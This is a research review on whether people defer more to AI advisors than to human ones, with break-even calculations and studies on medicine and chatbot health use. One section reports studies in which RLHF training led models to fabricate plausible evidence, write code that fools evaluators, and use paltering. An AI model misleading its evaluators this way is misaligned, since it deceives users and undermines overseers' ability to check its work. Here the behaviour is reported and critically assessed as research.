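In Experiment 4 of Jones and colleagues, participants with a human advisor guessed afterward whether it had been a person or an AI, and 53% guessed AI. There was no real difference in the advisor's success between those who guessed AI and those who guessed a person (51% in one group and 47% in the other). Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly, so the same comparison isn't possible for them.

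In these results, an AI label lowers people's stated opinion of advice in some settings, but it never clearly raises how much they follow it. The model's lead in Experiment 4 must therefore come mainly from what it wrote.

### Reasons, style and length

Wrong advice persuaded people more often in a conversation than in a one-line hint. Jones and colleagues used both to present the same wrong answers to people who were confident in the right ones. The hints, in Experiment 3, persuaded people 17% of the time, and the conversations 42%. The comparison is imperfect because the hints named an "LLM Assistant" while the conversations named only "an advisor", but the evidence on labels makes it unlikely that this matters much.

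Conversation also helped people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who never saw the correct answers, those who disagreed with a one-line hint in the opening rounds accepted it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. After a conversation, they accepted the advisor's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was true and 48% when it was false. Conversation therefore increased acceptance of both true and false answers, but it did so more for true ones. Anyone who argues that a model's persuasive explanations add risk has to weigh this benefit against it.

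It is less clear why the explanations persuade people. Length alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the number of messages in a conversation had little or no relation to the advisor's success, although the researchers counted messages, not words. When the advisor's opening message included flattery, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high. But flattery can't explain most of the gap between model and human advisors, because GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

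Style by itself can change how people judge advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote financial recommendations in the neutral, analytical style of a chatbot, the structured style of a certified planner and the chatty style of an online forum, without changing the facts, figures or core reasoning. The 285 participants preferred the planner's style to the chatbot's on nine of ten ratings, including how far they would rely on the advice. Most of this preference remained when the text carried no label, and correct labels added little. So AI-style writing isn't automatically more convincing, and may be less convincing than a good human professional's. However, the participants were rating advice on invented people's problems and risked no money of their own.

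In other comparisons, people liked the model's writing better. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared answers from language models and people to questions about well-being. Readers more often recognized the models' answers as AI-written but still preferred them. But preferring an answer is different from acting on it, and one recent experiment separates the two.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with no one. The model wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisors about 65. Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors. Yet average donations did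 not differ significantly between the groups. Participants gave £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

This result refutes the idea that people do whatever the more impressive advisor recommends. It conflicts with Experiment 4 less than it seems to, because participants faced little disagreement from their advisors. When the advisors proposed an amount, the model's average (£36.70) was almost the same as the humans' (£35.90). The model approved of the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, and almost no advisor of either kind challenged the plan. A donation also has no correct answer, so a participant who wants to keep the money can reasonably ignore a good argument. On a question of fact, a good argument from someone who disagrees gives people a reason to think they were mistaken. The evidence that people defer more to models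 is therefore strongest for factual questions on which people are unsure and the model disagrees with them.

Human simulators could well have this advantage, since a model that copies people's conclusions can still explain them at length, with calculations and few careless slips. A tired friend who is mistaken about a landlord's rights might offer one sentence in support of their view, while a model can write a page defending the same mistake.

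### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

If evaluators reward explanations that convince them, training may make a model's answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training on approval. A second model learns to predict people's ratings, and the model being trained learns to give answers with high predicted ratings.

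Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, as a substitute for human ratings.

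After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers much more often. On the reading task, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with rewards based on ratings for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with rewards based on general chatbot preferences. On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs, so the increase wasn't due to laziness. Those programs were more tangled and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model made up more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less.

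This became a standard citation for the danger, but it is now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They fixed and reran one experiment and found no support for the original claim. They didn't rerun the others, so some of the effect may be real, but the rises of 18 to 24 points can't be used to estimate the effect of ordinary training.

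Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Evaluators gave the highest rating to more than 80% of its answers after training, up by 48% from before. In a marketplace scenario, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. But high ratings don't show that people believed wrong answers, which is what Wen and colleagues had tried to measure.

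The mechanism remains plausible, particularly for human simulators. Training that rewards a model for repeating its evaluators' shared mistakes also rewards it for phrasing those mistakes in the way the evaluators find most convincing. A human advisor who makes the same mistake has usually had far less practice defending it.

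## When does following the advice more often do harm?

A person who follows an advisor more often will adopt more of its mistakes, but also more of its corrections. Whether this does harm overall depends on how often the advisor is right when they disagree, and on how well the person can tell good advice from bad. For questions with two possible answers, a short formula combines these factors and gives the point at which following the advice more often starts to help.

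### The break-even point

The formula covers only disagreement cases, since a person whose advisor agrees with them has no new answer to adopt. On a two-option question, a disagreement also means that exactly one of the two is right. Let q be the share of disagreement cases in which the advisor is right, f_T the share of true advice that people adopt in these cases, and f_F the share of false advice that they adopt. People end up with the right answer when they adopt true advice or reject false advice, so

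accuracy after advice = q·f_T + (1 − q)(1 − f_F)

A client with some judgment about when to listen to an advisor can do better than one who always obeys or always ignores the advice. Suppose the advisor is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, and the client adopts 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the incorrect advice. The client gets 48 cases right by changing their mind and 20 by refusing to, for a total of 68. Always obeying would have given 60 right answers, and ignoring the advisor would have given 40.

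Now give the client an equally accurate but more persuasive advisor. If people adopt its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether the advice is true or false, the client gains 6 right answers and loses 4. With an advisor who is right in only 40 of the 100 disagreements, the same change would gain 4 and lose 6. The break-even value of q is then 0.5. It is higher if the persuasive advisor's lead is larger on false advice than on true advice. Write ΔT for its lead on true advice and ΔF for its lead on false advice. It leaves people better off only if

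q > ΔF / (ΔT + ΔF)

### What one experiment implies

Jones and colleagues ran an experiment comparing GPT-5 with human participants as advisors. In the final conversations, people adopted true advice (f_T) 65% of the time and false advice (f_F) 33% of the time when it came from humans, compared with 78% and 63% when it came from GPT-5. They therefore adopted the model's advice more often by 13 percentage points when it was true and 30 points when it was false, which puts the break-even point at 0.30 / (0.13 + 0.30), or about 70%. A model that is as accurate as a human advisor leaves people better off than the human does only if it is right in more than about 70% of disagreements.

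| Share of disagreements in which the advisor is right (q) | Accuracy of own first answer | Accuracy after human advice | Accuracy after the model's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.575 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.652 | 0.739 |

The column for human advice barely changes because people accepted about two-thirds of the true answers and rejected about two-thirds of the false ones. With the model, how well people do depends on how good its advice is.

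Both kinds of advice are better than none in all three rows. The model's advice makes people less accurate than their own first answers only if q is below about 0.45. For human advice, the threshold is about 0.34. At q = 0.5, replacing a human advisor with the model therefore adds risk, but someone who had nobody to ask is better off using the model.

The formula fits the experiment's results. The experiment was designed so that the advisors were right in half of the final disagreements. Participants' accuracy rose from 50% to 61% across the two groups, close to the average of 66% and 57.5%.

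This is an illustration from one study, and the 0.70 figure is uncertain. Each adoption rate comes from 60 to 70 conversations, so the two leads have standard errors of about 8 points. The break-even point would be 0.51 if the actual leads were 21 points on true advice and 22 on false advice, and 0.88 if they were 5 and 38 points.

The break-even point also depends on who counts as a human advisor. For sincere advisors, who argued for their own first answers, f_T was 0.56 and f_F was 0.43, which lowers the break-even point to 0.48. At q = 0.5, people advised by the model are then very slightly more accurate than those advised by sincere humans (0.575 against 0.565). This comparison may be fairer, but it is uneven in another way, because GPT-5 also had instructions to persuade and an assistant in ordinary use may push less hard. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that people lose accuracy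 by switching from a sincere human to an equally accurate model.

How often people adopt advice also varies with how sure they are of their own answers. Participants in that experiment were 90% confident, on average, in the answers their advisor disputed. In an earlier experiment, participants were very unsure of the disputed answers, and they adopted 76% of GPT-4.5's true answers and 82% of its false ones. Their accuracy on those questions was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. When people adopt most advice whether it is true or false, their accuracy rises and falls with their advisor's. The earlier experiment had no human advisors, so it doesn't show whether unsure people would have been more selective with a person.

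### How often is the advisor right when it disagrees?

An advisor's overall accuracy doesn't determine q, which depends just as much on the person asking. An advisor who is right 85% of the time will be wrong in most disagreements with someone who is right 95% of the time. If a is the advisor's accuracy, u is the user's and their errors are independent, then

q = a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + (1 − a)u]

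If the advisor and the user are equally accurate, q is 0.5, even when their errors are correlated. This is because when two people get the same number of questions right, the number that only the first got right equals the number that only the second got right. If the advisor is 85% accurate, the user is 70% accurate, and their errors are independent, q is 0.255 / 0.36, or about 0.71, just above the break-even point of 0.70.

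The next table uses the adoption rates from Experiment 4 to calculate accuracy over all questions for several pairs of users and advisors. It assumes that people keep any answer their advisor agrees with.

| User alone | Advisor alone | q | User with a human advisor | User with an equally accurate model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 68% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 77% | 73% |
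| 70% | 85% | 0.71 | 83% | 83% |
| 70% | 95% | 0.89 | 87% | 90% |
| 85% | 70% | 0.29 | 83% | 77% |

When the user and advisor are both right 70% of the time, a user who consults the model gets about 4 fewer answers right in 100 than one who consults the human, but still about 3 more than one who decides alone. This gap between the model and the human is greatest in the last row, where a skilled user consults a weaker advisor. This user would do best to decide alone, and gets about 8 fewer answers right in 100 with the model and 2 fewer with the human. Real experts may be harder to persuade than these rates imply, although the self-rated experts that Jones and colleagues studied were not.

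Correlated errors make disagreements rarer. Two advisors who are each right 70% of the time and err independently disagree on 42 questions in 100. A user and a model with that accuracy who make the same kinds of error, as in the fracture example with a κ of about 0.52, disagree on only 20. The model's disadvantage then shrinks from about 4 right answers in 100 to about 2, but its advice is also less useful because it leaves more of the user's mistakes uncorrected.

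For a human simulator, q may be well above 0.5. In the earlier example, each person makes 20 slips in 100 questions and shares another 10 errors with everybody else. The model makes only the 10 shared errors, which the user would make anyway. The two disagree only where the user has slipped, and in those cases the model is always right, so deferring to it more can only help.

That example assumes that misleading evidence fools everyone, but in practice some people usually see through it. Imagine 90 questions that 80% of people get right and 10 that only 40% get right. A simulator that gives the majority answer is right on the 90 and wrong on the 10. A typical user disagrees with it on 18 of the easier questions, where the simulator is right, and on 4 of the harder ones, where the user is right. The simulator is therefore right in 18 of the 22 disagreements, so q is about 0.82 and the average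 user gains by deferring. Deferring does harm on the 4 harder questions, to people who would have been right when most others were wrong.

Such people often know something that the model's evaluators did not. A patient may remember reacting badly to a drug, or an engineer may have seen a machine fail before. They have a low q on the questions where this knowledge matters, even if the same model corrects them on everything else. A high average q therefore gives little assurance to specialists or people with unusual cases.

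### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind and the right one takes some thought.

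In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT freely. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, with a short explanation in both cases. Participants consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Average confidence was 77% among people who could consult ChatGPT and 65% among those who worked alone.

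People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 points. Overall, people with an assistant that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the puzzles, about 5 points more than people without one.

A similar break-even calculation works here, using the share of all puzzles the assistant gets right. The table compares the first study with the third, in which some participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

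| Condition | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Average with assistant | Assistant accuracy needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 51% | 36% |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 50% | 31% |
| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63% | 53% |

People without the bonus and feedback did so poorly alone that even an assistant that was right on four puzzles in ten would have helped them. People with the bonus and feedback solved nearly two-thirds of the puzzles alone, and an assistant that was right half the time no longer helped them. They were also more careful, rejecting 42% of the assistant's wrong answers when they consulted it, compared with 20% in the other group, but this wasn't enough to make it useful. The figures for working alone in the third study come from a single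 puzzle per participant, so the exact accuracy an assistant needs in order to help is uncertain.

The rate at which participants followed wrong answers probably overstates how much they deferred. The assistant gave wrong answers that people tend to think of themselves, so some participants would have given them without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is the better measure, because it counts people who would otherwise have been right. In giving these common wrong answers, the faulty assistant behaved much as a human simulator would on puzzles that most people get wrong.

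Shaw and Nave write that surrender isn't inherently irrational and may be the best policy when the other system is better. Their experiments had no human advisors, so the results can't show that surrender to a machine is worse than surrender to a person. A confident friend who offered the same tempting answers might have lowered accuracy just as much.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists graded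 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

Expertise gave some protection, but the very experienced readers still misgraded most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the grades. Radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the gap in accuracy between images with right and wrong suggestions combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Because the BI-RADS scale has more than two grades, a reader can also reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong grade.

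A later mammogram study did compare readings with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers also looked at these cases for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Readers did worse with the AI than alone on these cases, but the cases were chosen because the AI failed. The overall effect depends on how many other cancers the AI helps readers find.

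A machine can mislead doctors when it fails and still do good overall. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez reviews, software that highlighted possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors can easily reject a false alarm by looking at the highlighted spot again. A wrong diagnosis with a well-written justification is harder to check, because evaluating it takes much of the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch.

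The trial closest to consulting a chatbot is by Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's ordinary recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had deliberately added errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the recommendations.

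Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half of the cases, so the average loss on those cases was about 28 points, assuming the errors had no effect on the rest.

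So AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have had AI training. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial couldn't test this because every participant had been trained. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that warnings attached to individual recommendations can reduce the damage.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

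In reply to the trial by Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that doctors are also misled when a human colleague gives them wrong information. If so, the 14-point drop is an effect of bad advice from any source, and isn't evidence against AI in particular.

The trial can't refute this, because both of its groups had AI advice and it compared only wrong recommendations with right ones. It is good evidence that physicians follow a chatbot's errors, but it doesn't measure an added risk, because it doesn't show what the same physicians would have done with a colleague's advice or with none.

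The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues gives the reply some direct support. The same wrong diagnosis reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist. A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians who weren't radiologists diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI. However, all the advice in the follow-up was correct, so the result is a gain in f_T, and the study didn't test how physicians respond to wrong advice from an AI.

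These experiments changed who the advice was said to come from but kept its wording the same. They partly support the reply, since doctors didn't follow a false diagnosis more often when told that a machine had made it. But a chatbot also writes differently from a colleague, and in Experiment 4 the model's false answers persuaded people more often than even the sincere human advisors' did. We don't know whether ChatGPT would also persuade doctors of a false diagnosis more often than a respected colleague giving the same one. The difference could be much smaller if the colleague explains things well.

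The reply also depends on the colleague making the same mistakes as often as the model. That is true by definition for a human-level model, so the reply is stronger here than it would be for an unreliable one. The case for an added risk then depends only on the difference in how readily doctors follow the model and the colleague.

### When experience doesn't correct the mistake

Following the advice might do little lasting harm if people noticed bad results and adjusted. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians do this when treating invented patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug, but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Each of the 105 physicians saw 60 patients,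 decided whether to give each one the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the recovery rates set by the researchers, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second, or 17 fewer recoveries per 100 patients because the physicians believed a false label. Afterward, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

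The second rating is almost exactly right, so the label didn't simply make physicians think the drug failed in those patients. But it did affect what they could observe, because a doctor who withholds a drug doesn't find out what it would have done. Physicians who gave the drug to more of the "barely sensitive" patients tended to rate it as more effective for them. In a second experiment, the physicians failed to realize that the drug was useless. Vinas and colleagues didn't test labels from a human colleague, and equally wrong ones might have been just as hard to unlearn. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that feedback alone will reduce deference to the right level.

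### The cost of following too little

People can also lose by trusting themselves too much. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it gained almost nothing from advice much better than their own judgment.

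The trial didn't measure why. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. In the second case, f_T was too low, and following the model more often would have helped even if the physicians had also accepted a few more errors. A 2026 JAMA essay, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than doctors and AI together, so human supervision could make care worse.

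That argument for more deference holds only if the model is more accurate than its users. If GPT-4 had been only as accurate as the physicians, it would have been right in about half of their two-way disagreements, and following it more often would not have made them more accurate unless they could tell when it was right.

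## Does an AI advisor reach more decisions, and what would people have done without it?

A model costs little and is available at any hour, so people may ask it about far more decisions than they would bring to a human advisor. If a model is wrong on 20 questions in 100, people who ask it 1,000 questions instead of 100 get 200 wrong answers instead of 20, but also 800 right answers instead of 80. Whether the extra answers leave people better or worse off depends on what they would have relied on without the model.

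In an invented example of 1,000 health decisions, people choose correctly 70% of the time after asking the model, the same rate as after asking a well-informed friend.

| What people would have used instead | Decisions | Right without the model | Right with the model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A professional | 200 | 170 | 140 | −30 |
| A well-informed friend | 200 | 140 | 140 | 0 |
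| A web search | 300 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| Their own judgment | 300 | 180 | 210 | +30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The gains and losses cancel, and they would still cancel with ten times as many consultations in the same proportions. But if 100 of the people in the fourth row would actually have seen a professional without the AI, there are 25 fewer right decisions overall, even though the error rate and the number of consultations are the same.

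The table leaves out people who would have made no decision without the model. They need to be considered separately, because a wrong answer from the model may be worse for them than no answer.

### Who asks chatbots about health

The best data are on health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. It found that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all respondents had used one to look for the cause of symptoms, 20% to get help with lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

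In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults by the health research organization KFF (2026), 29% said they used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024.

Some of the questions people ask AI advisors probably wouldn't have reached a human advisor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults, conducted from October 27 to December 22, 2025. Among those who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 42% did so because they wanted help outside normal business hours, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening. These sources don't show how many of the questions would otherwise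 have gone to a search engine, so we can't tell from them how much the total number of consultations has grown.

Some people also use AI for health advice because seeing a provider is too expensive or difficult. In the Gallup survey, 27% of recent users said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% said they couldn't pay, and 16% said they couldn't get access to a provider. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of those earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In an earlier poll, KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 adults from February 24 to March 2, 2026. Among those who had used AI for health in the past year, 19% said that not being able to afford a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same about having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave lack of a regular provider or appointment as a major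 reason.

In the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. In the KFF poll, 19% of users, or about 6% of all adults, named cost as a major reason for using them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that chatbots mainly serve people without doctors. But 6% of adults is still a lot of people, and for them the realistic alternative may be a search engine or nothing.

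### How many people skip the doctor?

In the same KFF poll, 42% of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other provider, and 58% of those who had asked about their mental health did not follow up with a professional. These figures are rough, with margins of error of 6 and 8 percentage points respectively, but they clearly show that a large share of these users did not follow up.

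They don't describe lost visits, though. Someone who asks what a word in a lab report means, or how much protein is in lentils, usually has no reason to see a doctor afterward. Others couldn't have seen one anyway. People who get health information elsewhere often don't check it with a doctor either. In KFF's May poll, only 36% of those who used social media for health information said they checked it with a provider every time or most of the time.

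Gallup asked more directly whether AI had led people not to see a provider they would otherwise have seen. Among recent users, 14% said yes, while 84% still saw a provider. Most use was alongside professional care, with 59% using AI for their own research before a visit and 56% after one.

In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese project the 14% to about 14 million adults. This seems too high, because about 66 million adults have asked AI about health at some point, according to the same survey, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The percentage also depends on people's guesses about what they would have done without the chatbot, and those guesses may be poor.

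Chatbot advice also leads some people to see a doctor. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026), a May 2026 survey by the company eHealth found that AI advice had led 37% of people who used it for health questions not to get care and 30% to get it. A company's poll of its customers is weak evidence, and the 37% is far above Gallup's 14%, perhaps because it covers a longer period or includes people who were only half considering a visit. Still, a count of skipped visits leaves out the visits that people made because of AI advice.

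Whether a skipped visit does harm depends on whether the person needed it. In the Gallup survey, 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% of recent users said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe, though users may be wrong about both. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. If ordinary users get advice like this, they will skip some visits they need and make some they don't. But the test used written cases, so it doesn't show what real patients would have done with or without the advice.

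People can also act on advice when they aren't deciding whether to see a doctor. naTemat's *17 mln Polaków pyta AI o zdrowie*, an article on a survey of 1,000 Polish adults, reports that 58% had used AI for health matters in the past year. Of these users, 19.2% had bought an over-the-counter medicine or supplement after a chatbot suggested it, and 8.3% had changed the dose of a medicine or stopped taking it without consulting a doctor. The second group is only about 48 people, but it is worrying because many people would otherwise have made no change to their medicine until their next appointment.

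### When people would have said "I don't know"

Doing nothing, or admitting that one doesn't know, is sometimes the best choice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still make that choice when a chatbot is available.

In five experiments, 3,132 participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline to answer. Some worked alone, and others could ask a chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that the chatbot would get wrong, because otherwise participants who declined less often might just have been sensibly relying on a good source. From the second experiment on, the researchers showed participants wrong answers that the chatbot had produced earlier.

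In some groups, participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. The table gives the share of questions on which participants abstained or answered correctly. The first two experiments, Studies 1a and 1b, looked only at abstention.

| Experiment | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
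| Study 1a | 0.36 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Study 1b | 0.44 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Study 2, money at stake | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Study 3, money at stake | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Study 4, money at stake | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

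Abstention nearly disappeared in every comparison. In Study 4 the chatbot's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do in many search engines, and the effect was just as large.

When no money was at stake in Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55 to 89 per 100 questions with the chatbot. Abstentions fell by about 16 per 100 questions and correct answers by about 18, so some people must have given up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one. Average confidence still rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

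Money made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, participants asked the chatbot on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they abstained a little more. But the rates in the table imply that the average participant still lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

The loss of accuracy isn't evidence about a model that is right as often as a human advisor, because the chatbot tested was almost always wrong. Even for these questions, the loss partly reflects the choice of chatbot, because three stronger models failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. The fall in abstention is more relevant, though Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether it is as large when the AI is usually right. They also had no group with a human advisor,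 and a friend who confidently named the color of the uniform might have stopped people from saying "I don't know" just as effectively.

If a human-level model does have this effect, we can work out when it would do harm. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost L and abstaining cost nothing. If the model is right on a share a of the questions that people would otherwise have declined, answering on its advice is better on average when a − (1 − a)L is above zero, which means

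a > L / (1 + L)

With equal stakes, as in the experiments, the model has to be right more than half the time. If a mistake does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might for someone thinking of stopping a medicine, the model has to be right more than 80% of the time. Abstaining can also do harm, for example when a tumor grows while the patient waits, and this lowers the threshold. If a right answer does 1 unit of good, a mistake does L units of harm, and abstaining does W units of harm, the threshold is (L − W) / (1 + L). With L = 4 and W = 1, it is 60%.

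The relevant accuracy is on questions people would otherwise have left alone, which are probably harder than average. A model that is right 80% of the time overall could easily be less accurate on them. Human advisors have the same weakness, but good ones often decline such questions, as a perfect human simulator would. Real models may answer them anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models reluctant to admit uncertainty. Extra mistakes on these questions seem the most plausible way for wider reach to add risk.

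### Does a chatbot beat what people already use?

For many health questions, people would otherwise have used a search engine. In the February–March KFF poll, 68% of adults had used one to look for health information in the past year. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advisors with what people would otherwise have used, in a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain.

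Each participant read descriptions of medical problems that might come up at home. For each problem, they rated what kind of care was needed, on a five-point scale from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named medical conditions that could explain it. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service.

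When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better or worse at choosing the level of care than people using their normal sources, but the people using their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

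Users often left out important symptoms, and the models didn't always ask about them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but users often didn't include it in their answer. The models offered 2.2 possible conditions on average, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

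The study took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Better models might ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues warn that higher scores on medical tests may not help real users. The result is also a reason for caution about the high satisfaction reported in surveys. Pew found that 95% of chatbot health users find the information at least somewhat helpful, but users can't easily tell whether a search would have served them as well.

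An AI advisor can compare favorably when the alternative is asking other people online. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked models' advice above the top-voted Reddit comments, but nobody tracked whether the advice helped anyone.

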